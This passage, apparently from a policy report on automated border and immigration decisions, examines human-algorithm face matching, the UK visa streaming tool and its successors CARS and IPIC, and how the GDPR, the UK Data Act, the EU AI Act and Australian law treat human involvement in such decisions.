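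A little algebra shows why that matters. Measure how well a judge separates the two kinds of pair by the distance between her average scores for them, in units of the typical spread within each kind. Call this distance *d₁* for the software and *d₂* for the officer. If one puts their scores on the same scale and averages them, the distance for the pair is

(d₁ + d₂) ÷ √(2(1 + r))

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Two judges who each have a distance of 3 reach 4.2 together if their errors are independent (r = 0). At r = 0.5 they reach only 3.5, and if they always err together (r = 1) they stay at 3. An officer who has absorbed the software's verdict provides less of a second opinion, even if she is as perceptive as before.

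When the officer's and the software's errors are independent, the formula implies that a simple average of their judgments is more accurate than the software alone only if the officer's distance is more than about 0.41 times the software's.

The algorithms in the 2018 study are out of date. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the Australian officers' error rates of 14% and 6% correspond to a distance of about 2.6 standard deviations between the average scores for matching and non-matching faces. On the same assumption, the algorithm that ranked 112th in NIST's test in March 2026 had a distance of about 7.0. Averaging its scores with an officer's would improve on the algorithm alone only if the officer's distance were more than 0.41 times the algorithm's, or about 2.9, so averaging with a typical officer from the Australian test would make the result slightly worse. Giving the algorithm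 more weight would avoid this. The best possible weights would raise the distance from about 7.0 to 7.5, but an authority would have to measure each officer's ability to set them.

The comparison is rough, because bell curves are unreliable for errors as rare as one in a million, and lookalikes would reduce the software's advantage. Even so, the finding that an algorithm gains from a skilled human partner is based on tests of software far weaker than border agencies can now buy, paired with people much more skilled than most passport officers. The 2019 NIST report that DHS cites for its 98% match rate is also old. White and colleagues suggest halving an algorithm's benchmark score to estimate its real performance, but this applies only where a person must choose from a list, as in their experiment.

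The evidence about people has aged less. Algorithms have improved enormously since 2014, but there is little reason to think that officers' eyesight has.

### From the laboratory to the desk

Laboratory tasks differ from passport control in ways that could make performance look better or worse than it is at the border. Participants usually see two photographs, while an officer sees a living person who moves and talks, and the officer can also ask about a detail in the passport or take fingerprints. The Australian desk test used live people, which makes its 14% more relevant than most laboratory figures, but the officers there couldn't question them.

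Experiments also contain far more impostors than borders do, often in half of all pairs of faces. *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) compared sessions in which half the pairs were mismatches with sessions in which a tenth were. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when they were rare. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell, 2010) had found no such effect, so psychologists don't agree on its size. In both experiments, mismatches were far more common than impostors are at an airport. If an officer saw 100,000 travellers a year and one in 435,000 was a detectable impostor, she would meet one about every four years.

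Time pressure may also make officers less accurate than experimental participants, who can often take as long as they like. Fysh and Bindemann (2017) note in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* that people become steadily worse at spotting mismatches over a long session. Breaks may not solve this, since Alenezi and colleagues found that neither enforced rest nor switching desks kept participants accurate. British rules that limit time at the gate monitors may therefore help officers stay alert without much improving their face matching.

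Volunteers in an experiment risk nothing by accepting a wrong label, but an officer may fear being blamed for admitting an impostor. That fear could make her more careful or simply more suspicious, and an experiment on students can't show which effect would be stronger at a passport desk.

Fysh and Bindemann point out that the true number of impostors is unknown because border records are inadequate. An agency could get better evidence by sending testers to its desks with lookalikes' passports and varying whether officers see the software's result before or after making their own comparison. If officers caught more testers when they judged first, the agency would have a reason to delay the result by a few seconds.

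## The United Kingdom's visa streaming tool and its successors

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office used software it called the streaming tool to rate United Kingdom visa applications green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. An officer still decided every application, and unlike Canada's software, the tool couldn't approve any part of one. But the rating affected how long an officer spent on the application and whether a manager had to agree to the decision.

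David Bolt, Neal's predecessor as chief inspector, examined the tool twice. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, described a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ended in a colour. Staff at the Croydon visa office recalled that temporarily deleting one question had turned some green cases amber. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, reported that the tool had become a database that gave points for nationality and other factors, such as age, occupation and travel history. It also gave applicants points for what other people had done, using quarterly figures from enforcement staff on the "immigration harm" they attributed to particular groups over the previous 12 months.

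### What the colour changed

Amber and red applications needed more checks, such as verifying documents or telephoning an employer, so officers had lower daily targets for them. The table shows Croydon's targets for visitor visas, with the results for January and February 2017. The minutes are based on an officer working seven and a half hours without a break.

| Rating | Daily target per officer | Minutes per application | Applications | Refused |
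|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

Red applications made up 27% of the total but about 74% of the refusals. The tool may have been good at finding weak applications, or officers may have refused more people because they had seen the red rating.

Croydon's officers approved 72% of the settlement applications rated red but only 62.5% of those rated amber, so the colours did not predict the outcome well for these cases. Officers had a target of 12 settlement cases a day, which allowed more than 37 minutes for each. The colour may have influenced them less when they had time to read the file, although the tool may also have been worse at rating these applications.

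Some officers worked much faster than the targets. Bolt calculated that officers in Istanbul spent just over three minutes on each decision at a busy time in late 2016. Managers said that they had borrowed staff and that some people may have worked longer days, so the true figure may be a little higher. A higher rating also did not guarantee more scrutiny. In one amber case, an officer recorded that the extra checks were complete, but the Home Office later admitted that nobody had done them.

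### The effort of disagreeing

Officers usually needed a manager's agreement to approve a red application or refuse a green one, but not to follow the colour. Approving a green application also took less work because the officer didn't have to keep copies of the applicant's documents.

It is reasonable to have a second person review unusual decisions, and Bolt thought these reviews were catching errors in the riskier cases. But they were required only for decisions that went against the colour, so no manager had to look at a wrongly refused red application except as part of general quality checks. Croydon's five managers had more than 3,600 decisions against the colour to review in two months, and they told inspectors that they had been unable to do any random checks.

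Bolt warned in 2017 that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool". He was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Managers told his inspectors that the colour was only an indication of risk, but when the inspectors later disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them.

The Home Office strongly rejected the warning, and Bolt found some support for its position in 2019. He watched an officer approve two linked red applications after checking the evidence, and learned that officers were approving 55% of red visitor applications from Africa. He was less sure that officers considered green applications individually, since they approved 99.5% of those from Africa. Internal guidance said that the number of green refusals "should be minimal".

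### How a rating can confirm itself

The campaigners who challenged the tool argued that its ratings could reinforce themselves. If one bad year raises a nationality's score, officers examine more of its applicants closely and refuse more of them, and those refusals can raise the next score. ETIAS's indicators and Canada's models carry the same risk.

Here is an invented example. Two groups each send 1,000 applicants a year, and in both groups 100 of the 1,000 would break the terms of their visas. The groups therefore have the same true risk. Officers do one of two kinds of check:

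- With a light check, officers refuse 30 of every 100 rule-breakers and 10 of every 900 honest applicants, a refusal rate of 4%.
- With a close check, they refuse 80 of every 100 rule-breakers and 60 of every 900 honest applicants, a refusal rate of 14%.

Only red applications get a close check. In the first year, the tool rates 20% of applications from group A and 40% of those from group B red. After each year, the authority compares each group's refusal rate with the average for both, which is 7%. It then sets the group's red share at 30%, plus 15 points for every percentage point the group's refusal rate is above the average, or minus 15 points for every point below.

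| Year | Group A rated red | Group A refused | Group B rated red | Group B refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.0% | 40% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 15% | 5.5% | 45% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 4.75% | 52.5% | 9.25% |

By the third year, officers refuse group B almost twice as often as group A. They wrongly refuse about 36 honest applicants from group B and 14 from group A. The extra scrutiny of group B doesn't improve security. Officers miss 110 rule-breakers across the two groups in the first year and the same number in the third, because the closer checks have only moved from one group to the other.

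The gap doesn't have to grow. Let *h* be the difference in refusal rates between close and light checks, here 0.10, and let *k* be the number of points by which the red share rises for each extra point of refusals, here 15. Each year the gap between the groups' red shares is multiplied by

k × h

In the example this is 1.5, so the gap grows by half each year until one group reaches 0% or 100%. If the authority reacted less strongly, with *k* at 5, the gap would halve each year and the effect of the bad year would fade. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes the challengers as calling the bias "self-amplifying". Whether they were right depends on how strongly refusals affected the ratings.

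The result also depends on whether refusals affected the ratings. If the authority instead based the ratings on breaches by people it had admitted, group B would look safer in the third year. About 4.8% of its admitted visitors would break the rules, compared with 7.0% of group A's, because closer checks had kept out more of group B's rule-breakers. If the authority detected breaches equally well in both groups, these data would bring the ratings closer together again.

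The evidence about the real tool is mixed. In 2017 managers gave breaches of visa conditions as an example of the data it used. But Bolt later saw internal guidance that listed approval rates and previous refusals among the standard "building blocks" of streaming. This supports the campaigners' account but does not show how much weight refusals had.

Refusals were also unreliable evidence of risk. Bolt's inspectors examined 99 visitor refusals from January 2017 and disputed 16 of them. The Home Office reversed six of these and agreed to reassess another seven. A mistaken refusal could also lead to a second one. Officers refused a delivery driver in Israel whose employer was paying for a staff trip, although the employer had confirmed his account. The Home Office reversed the decision after the group had travelled, then refused him again because the employer would no longer pay. Bolt thought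 it unreasonable that this second refusal might count against the driver in future.

### The challenge that never reached a hearing

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, sought judicial review of the tool with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology. In a judicial review, a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), JCWI and Foxglove argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully under the Equality Act 2010 and was irrational.

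Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* claims that the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities whose applicants automatically got a red rating. Bolt describes nationality as one score among several, which neither confirms nor rules out this claim. A high enough score for a nationality would have had the same effect as a list.

A Home Office spokesperson defended the tool in IT Pro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*, saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office also said the tool fully complied with equality law. Caroline Nokes (2019), then immigration minister, had made much the same defence in *2019 Speech on Visa Processing*, adding that decision makers did not discriminate by age, gender, religion or race.

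Officers made the final decisions, and they approved nearly half of the visitor applications rated red in Croydon. But the rating determined whether an officer was expected to decide 75 applications a day or 25, and which decisions needed a manager's agreement. By the causal test, the rating was an autonomous step in a process where a human made the final decision.

The Home Office had a better argument available, because equality law allows a minister to authorise closer scrutiny of certain nationalities. Neal (2023) notes in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that an authorisation covering visas was in force at the time. Using nationality was therefore not automatically unlawful, and a court would have had to consider whether the authorisation covered what the tool did.

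No court ruled on the challenge. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and it stopped on 7 August. According to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented JCWI, the redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. The Home Office also promised to assess the effects of any new system on equality and data protection, and to disclose the results. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that it expected to finish the redesign by 30 October. The Home Office presented the change as the result of its own review in a statement carried by Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

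The pandemic made the withdrawal easier by sharply reducing the number of applications. Senior managers later told Neal's inspectors that it had been a good time to replace the tool.

Foxglove calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The case led to the tool's withdrawal, but no judge ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory or irrational, whether the feedback loop existed, or whether sorting applications could be treated separately from deciding them. Anyone who challenges a similar tool has to argue these points from the beginning.

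### From risk to complexity

The replacement sorts visitor applications by how complex they are to decide, instead of by risk. At first, staff checked four things by hand:

- whether the applicant had visited the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the last five years
- whether the trip would cost her no more than 10% of her annual income
- whether she or her sponsor had been in work for the past two years
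- whether she planned to stay for less than a month

An applicant who met at least three of these tests was "non-complex", and a junior officer considered the application. A more senior officer considered the rest. The tests don't mention nationality, but people from rich countries can pass them more easily. For example, someone who earns £20,000 a year passes the spending test with a £2,000 trip, but someone who earns £10,000 fails it with the same trip.

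The Home Office began using nationality again in October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation. It chooses nationalities by how many of their nationals claim asylum or how often officers refuse their applications under certain rules on false statements and documents. Part of the feedback loop could therefore return. If officers check one nationality's documents more closely, they will probably find more false ones, and those refusals help keep the nationality on the list. This loop is narrower than the one the campaigners described, because an officer must find deception and can't refuse someone under these rules just for seeming unlikely to go home.

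A month later, the Home Office automated part of the sorting and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). By the end of 2022, CARS had 41 profiles for sending applications to senior officers, covering 21 nationalities and each combining nationality with other features. One was broad enough to match many applicants, and the Home Office justified it by noting that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile didn't require any particular check, so Neal's inspectors found it hard to see how it would reduce the risk. The Home Office replied that sending the application to a senior officer was itself additional scrutiny.

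Neal concluded that, on balance, CARS complied with equality law, though one manager's description of it as "legally bulletproof" was optimistic. Ten of the 45 equality assessments behind the profiles were overdue for review. Inspectors read ten of the 45 in detail, and five of those took statistics from Wikipedia.

#### Whether the new labels influence officers

A Home Office manager told inspectors that under the old system, "red was refuse and green was issue", and that the new labels influenced decisions less. Neal's inspectors read 100 case files and found no sign in 81 of them that the label had affected the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they had taken the label into account. The officers explained that this was standard wording. That may well be true, but if so, the notes cannot be used to tell whether the label affected those decisions.

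The label affects how long people wait. Within 15 working days, officers had decided 92% of the non-complex applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, but only 50% of the complex ones. Applicants in both groups pay the same standard fee. The closer checks do find fraud. In one week, Croydon's checking team identified 80 to 100 forged documents in applications that CARS had sent to it, notably more than before CARS.

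Junior officers told the inspectors that they either approve an application or pass it to a senior colleague. This resembles one-sided automation, except that a person gives the quick approval. Applications they pass on don't count towards their target of 40 to 50 a day, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful cases. Approval also spares applicants a likely long wait, since 66% of the applications passed on took more than 15 working days.

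Staff also had their own rules outside the software. At one office, officers had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors weren't satisfied that there was a legal basis for this. An unofficial rule is harder to challenge than the streaming tool was, because applicants are even less likely to know it exists.

The Home Office has since extended this kind of sorting beyond visitors. In April 2025 it issued *Complexity Application Routing Solution (Family Migration)*, staff guidance on using a "semi-automated" version for family applications. Another version sorts applications from refugees' relatives. The Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution (Family Reunion Protection)* allows this version to discriminate directly by nationality only with a ministerial authorisation.

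### Recommending enforcement action

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends what immigration officials should do next about a person. Its recommendations cover cases in the residence scheme for EU citizens, immigration bail conditions, and deportations, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials.

According to a Home Office explanation published by the ICO, the data protection regulator, managers choose rules that include or exclude certain records, and IPIC lists the matching cases in order of priority. An official then accepts or rejects a recommendation depending on whether the action is appropriate. The Home Office says that IPIC is "not an automated decision-making tool" and that officials have no targets for how many recommendations they accept.

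On this account, a human is in the loop for the action, but the system orders the list autonomously, which affects whose case an official considers first.

According to EIN's account of the training documents, an official who rejects a recommendation has to tick boxes and write an explanation, while one who accepts it doesn't have to explain anything. This difference in effort gives officials a reason to agree, even if they have no targets to meet. Laboratory studies suggest that people already tend to follow a machine's answer when they lose nothing by agreeing.

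The streaming tool also made disagreement more work, but in both directions, since an officer needed a manager's agreement either to refuse a green application or to approve a red one. With IPIC, it is easier to accept the recommended action, which may be a step towards deporting someone.

Written reasons for rejecting a recommendation can help to correct bad rules, as in airline screening. The Home Office could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation. For an action as serious as deportation, the reason for accepting is arguably more important.

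Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) asks the regulator to examine IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint, filed on 18 August 2025, argues that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The acceptance rate alone wouldn't settle this, because a high rate could mean either that the rules are good or that officials aren't checking. A more informative test would be to require a reason for accepting recommendations too, and see how the rate changes.

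### Summarising asylum interviews

The Home Office has also tested a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. The summary affects which details of the applicant's account the official notices, and asylum claims often depend on such details. The tool can therefore influence a decision even though it doesn't rate the applicant or recommend an outcome.

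In its 2025 evaluation of the trial, the Home Office reported that the summaries saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. It also reported that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and it removed these from the trial.

In everyday use, the official would have to find the faulty summaries herself. A wrong date may stand out if it conflicts with another document, but a summary that leaves out a threat against the applicant's brother can seem complete. To find the omission, she has to go back to the transcript, and reading all of it carefully may take up most of the 23 minutes saved. References to the transcript help her check the statements in the summary, but they don't help her find omissions.

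## How the law decides whether a human took the decision

When someone challenges a border tool, the government usually replies that an official took the decision. How much that reply helps the government depends on the law that applies. Under European data protection law, it depends on how much the official contributed, while under the EU's AI Act it depends mostly on what the tool is for. In Australia, the Migration Act treats a decision by an approved computer program as the minister's own.

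### Article 22 and the token human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The courts treat this right as a ban, so nobody has to invoke it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A border authority will nearly always have to rely on such a law, because it has no contract with the traveller and her consent means little if she has to go home unless she gives it.

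European data regulators have issued guidelines on what these terms mean. Palmiotto reports that the guidelines list refusal of entry and denial of citizenship among decisions with legal effects. Other decisions count if they could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A refused travel authorisation would qualify, but ten extra minutes at a passport desk probably wouldn't.

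A flag that leads to an investigation is harder to classify. In a case about SyRI, software the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud, campaigners argued that sending a risk report about someone was an automated decision. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that such a report affected people significantly, although it had no legal effect. The court didn't decide whether Article 22 applied, but it took the report's effect into account when it assessed whether the scheme violated the right to private life. A border flag that leads officials to question a couple about their marriage could have a similar effect, even if the couple keep their visas.

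The word "solely" is the hardest part of Article 22 to apply. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the article, an authority could employ someone to approve every automated decision without reviewing it. The guidelines therefore require meaningful involvement by a person who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the outcome. Palmiotto adds that courts and regulators look at the whole organisation, including staff training, reporting lines and chains of approval.

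Under that approach, the rules around the British visa streaming tool would matter as much as its software. Officers usually needed a manager's agreement to depart from the tool's rating, so they had only partial authority to change the outcome. Their involvement could still be meaningful under such a rule, but a court would have good reason to ask how often managers agreed and how long officers had to prepare a case.

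*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an outsider can rarely prove whether a human really made a decision. The authority has the logs and the staffing figures, while the applicant usually has only a refusal letter.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice gave its first ruling on Article 22 in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

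In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score which plays "a determining role" in granting credit is itself an automated decision, even though another company takes the final step. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The German court had also pointed out that if only the bank counted as taking the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same problem can arise when one border authority writes the rules and another applies the result. Under ETIAS, the Central Unit at Frontex will write the risk indicators, while a national unit will decide the applications that match them.

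This test would give different results for the border systems described so far. National passenger information units reject about four of every five flags on airline passengers, so those flags don't determine what the units pass on. If ETIAS finds an entry ban and the national unit confirms that it concerns the applicant, the unit must refuse travel authorisation. The match then determines the outcome, even though a person has checked it. ETIAS risk indicators fall in between, because the law requires an individual assessment and nobody yet knows how often officials will decide against a hit.

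The streaming tool gives an odder result. Croydon officers refused only about half of the visitor applications rated red, well short of "almost all cases", but they approved more than 96% of those rated green. If either colour played a determining role, it was probably green. (This is only a thought experiment, since the Home Office withdrew the tool in 2020 and later rulings of the Court of Justice don't bind British courts.)

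These rates don't show whether the colour influenced the officers, but an experiment could. Suppose officers refuse 90% of the applications rated red. An authority could give copies of those files to other officers with the rating changed to green. If they still refused 85%, the colour would have mattered little, but if they refused 30%, it would account for most of the refusals. No court has asked for such an experiment, but without one, a "determining role" is hard to establish for any tool whose users sometimes disagree with its output. Palmiotto similarly argues that the SCHUFA case was clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank exercised no real discretion, and that few other cases will be that clear.

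#### Decisions made in stages

Border decisions usually pass through several stages, some automated and some not. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications in applying Article 22 to such processes, and border systems provide an example of each.

Human review may be adequate overall but missing for some people. An office could study most visa files carefully but accept the software's recommendations for one group without checking them. A member of that group could not tell from the office's average review time whether anyone had reviewed her case.

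It may also be unclear which step counts as the decision. The Home Office said the streaming tool only allocated applications, but its critics said the allocation decided them.

Another question is whether Article 22 applies only if an effect actually happens. ETIAS will check every applicant against its watchlist. The check could have serious consequences for anyone, but most applicants will get their authorisation within minutes. If only actual effects count, Article 22 will cover the check for some applicants but not others, and the authority can't know which until the software has run.

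Automation early in the process can also rule out some outcomes before an official sees the case. When IPIC, the British enforcement tool, ranks cases by priority, an official may carefully consider each case she opens but never reach those at the bottom of the list.

The last complication is that focusing on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, considers this perhaps the most important of the five, because earlier automation shapes the choices seen by the person making the final decision. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many real systems.

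The SCHUFA judgment, two years later, partly addresses the problem by allowing courts to treat an early score as a decision. It helps less when the early step changes only the order or intensity of review.

#### Does a yes count?

Article 22 doesn't say that the legal effect must be bad. Its counterpart for police work, Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, covers only "adverse" legal effects. According to Palmiotto, Binns and Veale infer from this contrast that lawmakers meant the GDPR to cover favourable decisions too. That reading is reasonable, and the ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, British guidance on the old rules, also says that effects "can be positive or negative".

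If so, Norway's automatic grants of residence and ETIAS's automatic approvals both fall under Article 22, and they are lawful only because legislation authorises them.

This leads to a strange distribution of rights. An applicant whom ETIAS approves automatically has been subject to an automated decision and is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, though she is unlikely to want it. If there is a hit, an official makes the decision, so the applicant does not have the special rights in Article 22 unless he can show that the official's part was token or that the hit played a determining role. He keeps the ordinary rights to see and correct his data.

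At European gates, the Schengen Borders Code requires a guard to authorise each crossing. If the guards do so meaningfully, the decision isn't solely automated. If they only watch a monitor while the barriers open, Article 22 applies and the government needs a law that authorises automated decisions. The Code could hardly be that law, since it requires a guard to act.

The Law Enforcement Directive's narrower rule matters wherever border control overlaps with policing. It covers an automated decision to search or detain someone, but not one to let them pass. Which regime applies depends on the authority and its purpose, and Palmiotto notes that the ETIAS regulation doesn't clearly separate immigration control from law enforcement.

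### Britain's new default

The United Kingdom has had different rules since 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles don't apply to decisions taken before that date.

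A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The authority must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use special category data, which includes health data, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. These decisions need explicit consent or a basis in contract or law.

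When a British passport gate admits a visitor, it grants her leave to enter without an officer taking part. This has a legal effect, and the new rules aren't limited to adverse effects, so it is a significant decision under Article 22A. Because the decision also depends on a face comparison, the relaxation makes little difference to gates, and the government still has to rely on the legislation that allows a gate to grant leave.

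The safeguards can matter even to someone who has just been let in. The short-course students whom gates admitted on the wrong terms in 2019, for example, needed an official who could change the machine's decision.

The new default matters more for visa software. It weakens the strongest general obstacle to refusing an application without a human taking the decision. If a program refused applications based on income, travel history and length of stay, using no biometric or other special category data, data protection law would once have prohibited this unless an exception applied. It now allows such refusals by default, provided the safeguards exist. Other law would still restrict them, including equality law and the immigration rules on who may refuse an application, and the Home Office says that its officers take these decisions.

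The extent of the weakening will depend on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. In judging this, the new law requires the authority to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that declare certain kinds of human involvement meaningful or not, so they could decide whether an official's click on a Home Office screen counts.

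*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the new rules are ambiguous and encourage token human involvement. This is because an authority avoids the safeguards altogether if it can call its official's part in a decision meaningful. The person affected then also loses the right to information about the program's logic, which, according to *Unequal Uncertainty*, now covers only decisions subject to those safeguards.

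Evidence from recruitment suggests that organisations misjudge whether their software is making decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the ICO, the British data protection regulator, that their software only supported decisions. The regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and the software was in effect deciding. A border authority has different pressures and better-trained staff, but it has a stronger motive to label its systems "support". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance issued in March, is meant to clarify the test and inform a statutory code of practice.

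British police and other law enforcement bodies follow a separate version, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which covers only adverse decisions. It lets an authority skip the safeguards where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation or public security, as long as a human reconsiders the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable". A passenger whom a program selected for detention might therefore get meaningful human involvement only after his flight had left.

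In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change. It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The European Parliament and national governments must agree to the proposal before it can become law. The change would have little effect at the border, where authorities rely on legislation rather than contracts.

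### The AI Act sorts tools by their use

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, resembles product safety law. It bans some uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on others, which it lists as high-risk. Those duties cover documentation, testing, human oversight and the quality of training data. Whether a use is listed depends little on whether a human takes the final decision.

Annex III of the Act contains the list, and it treats the parts of border control as follows.

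| Use of AI at the border | Treatment in Annex III |
|---|---|
| Confirming that a traveller is the person she claims to be | Outside the high-risk biometric category |
| Verifying travel documents | Outside the high-risk border category |
| Detecting, recognising or identifying people in border control | High-risk |
| Assessing the security, health or irregular migration risk a person poses | High-risk |
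| Helping officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications | High-risk |
| Lie detectors and similar tools | High-risk |

A gate that checks a passport and compares the traveller's face with the photograph on its chip performs the tasks in the first two rows. On the best reading, such a gate isn't high-risk, though a face comparison could arguably count as "recognising" a person. A tool that only advises a visa officer normally is high-risk. So the gate is probably subject to lighter duties than the tool, even though the gate acts alone and the tool can't grant or refuse anything.

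One argument for the Act placing these duties on risk scores rather than one-to-one comparisons is that errors in risk scores are harder to notice. A one-to-one comparison answers a narrow question, the traveller knows it is happening, and a false non-match sends her to an officer who can correct it. A risk score may be based on her nationality or occupation, and she may never learn that it exists.

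But the case covers only honest travellers, not impostors, who benefit from differences in false match rates between groups. Testing for such differences is the sort of thing high-risk status would require. The category also depends on a technical choice that travellers can't see, because a contactless gate becomes high-risk if it searches many records instead of checking one.

A tool can also escape the list if it is not an AI system, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. An ETIAS indicator that officials wrote by hand might therefore fall outside the Act, while one that a program derived from past refusals would fall within it, even though both could produce the same hit for an applicant. Hildebrandt warned in 2022 that AI laws would leave this gap if they did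 not cover simple rule-based decision support. Canada's directive avoids the gap by covering any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment.

A provider can also argue that a listed tool poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption might cover software that sorts applications by language. It wouldn't cover a tool like the streaming tool, because systems that profile people never qualify.

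Under Article 86, someone adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Palmiotto notes that the European Parliament added this right during the negotiations. It applies even if an official made the decision, so a refused visa applicant could use it where Article 22 didn't cover her case. Checking how many authorities use such tools will be harder, because the Act puts border systems in a non-public part of its register.

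#### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

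Baum and Laux point out that Article 14 differs in kind from Article 22, which lawyers widely read as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 asks for a human on the loop. An authority can therefore comply with Article 14 and still take decisions that are solely automated under Article 22. For example, a well-trained official might watch a stream of automatic visa decisions and have a working stop button. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* reaches the same conclusion from the SCHUFA judgment, because an attentive overseer doesn't change the fact that a score determined the outcome.

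Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The exception removes the rule from some of the places where it could do most good. Australian passport officers accepted a photograph of the wrong person 14% of the time. If two officers each wrongly confirm false matches at that rate, but judge independently and must both agree, they wrongly confirm about 2%. They also miss more real matches, about 12% if each officer alone wrongly rejects 6%. A government might reasonably find that too many missed matches for a terrorism watchlist, and two officers who have both seen the software's answer won't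 be fully independent anyway. It is less clear why the extra missed matches would be unacceptable for every kind of border check.

#### When the duties start

Little of this binds border authorities yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

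The EU's own databases have longer to comply. Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, AI components of large systems such as EES, ETIAS and the Visa Information System have until the end of 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027. EES has been running since 2025, so the later deadline applies to any AI in it. Under that wording, an ETIAS component that entered service in July 2027 would have more than three years to comply, but one that entered service that September would not.

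### Australia: the minister is taken to have decided

Under European law, the recurring question is whether a human really took part in the decision. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 makes that question unnecessary. The minister may arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make any decision that the minister could make under migration law. The minister "is taken to have" made any decision the program makes.

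Section 495A makes the minister responsible for a computer's decision, so an applicant can challenge it as the minister's, and the government can't reply that nobody made it. The section also covers unfavourable decisions, so Australia automates only favourable ones as a matter of policy, not because the section requires it. The section doesn't guarantee a human review. Section 495B lets the minister replace certain computer decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant, but the minister has no duty to consider doing so.

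British law reaches a similar result for visitors at the gates. Such provisions may look like formalities until one sees what happens without them.

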